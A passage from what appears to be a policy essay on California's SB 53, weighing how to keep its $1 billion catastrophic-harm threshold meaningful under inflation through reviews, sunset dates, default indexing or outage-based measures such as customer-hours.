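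A smaller change would add "catastrophic risk" to the definitions that California reviews every year. Under the act, reviewers now have to keep up with technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, so an amendment should also have them report what $1 billion is worth in 2025 dollars. From 2027 they should also have some evidence about incidents, because SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office recorded which incidents qualified through property damage alone, the reviewers could see whether the falling threshold was bringing in any more incidents. The Legislature would still have to adopt their recommendations, and a review wouldn't give legislators much reason to act on the information it provides.

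An expiry date would give legislators a reason to revisit the threshold, but it carries risks. If the whole act lapsed after ten years, developers who disliked it would only need to block its renewal, not win a vote for repeal. Hacker describes this kind of obstruction, but here the whole act would be at stake rather than a dollar figure. If only the dollar threshold lapsed, the casualty threshold would survive, but an attack that destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody would no longer meet the definition. Legislators could also renew either one without reviewing the number, as the four extensions of the terrorism insurance program showed.

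A milder version would attach a default to the deadline. If the legislature had not voted on the threshold by, for example, January 2036, the figure would automatically rise to the amount that restored its 2025 purchasing power. Legislators would have ten years to pass a different figure, and if they did nothing, the default set in advance would apply. This is close to ordinary indexing with a ten-year interval. Its advantage is political, because the deadline gives developers and their critics a set time to argue over the threshold.

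### Measuring harm without money

Legislators could also avoid the effects of inflation by measuring harm in something other than dollars. SB 53 already does this for stolen model weights and loss of control, where a single injury is enough to require a report. For attacks on power, water or communications, a law could count the people affected or the hours of service they lose.

Suppose the $940 million attack on a regional electricity company had also left 800,000 customers without power for five days, a total of 96 million customer-hours. A threshold of 50 million customer-hours would cover the same attack in 2026 or 2056, regardless of inflation or repair costs. Outsiders could also check the figure fairly easily because electricity companies keep records of their outages, whereas a damage estimate depends on how the assessor values old transformers.

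But physical counts can drift too. The 200-transaction limit in the sales tax laws became stricter because people bought more online. States also disagreed about what counted as a transaction. An hour without electricity or internet access will probably do more harm in an economy that relies more on AI, so a fixed number of customer-hours could represent a more serious loss. The threshold would then become too lenient, whereas inflation makes the dollar threshold stricter.

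A threshold based on lost service would also miss much of the harm that the dollar threshold covers. A model could steal $2 billion or destroy a warehouse full of goods without causing a power outage. A service threshold would therefore work better as a third way to qualify, alongside casualties and property damage, than as a replacement for the $1 billion threshold. Legislators would also have to justify treating 50 million hours without power as equivalent to fifty people killed or seriously injured, and they could not use a price index to do so.
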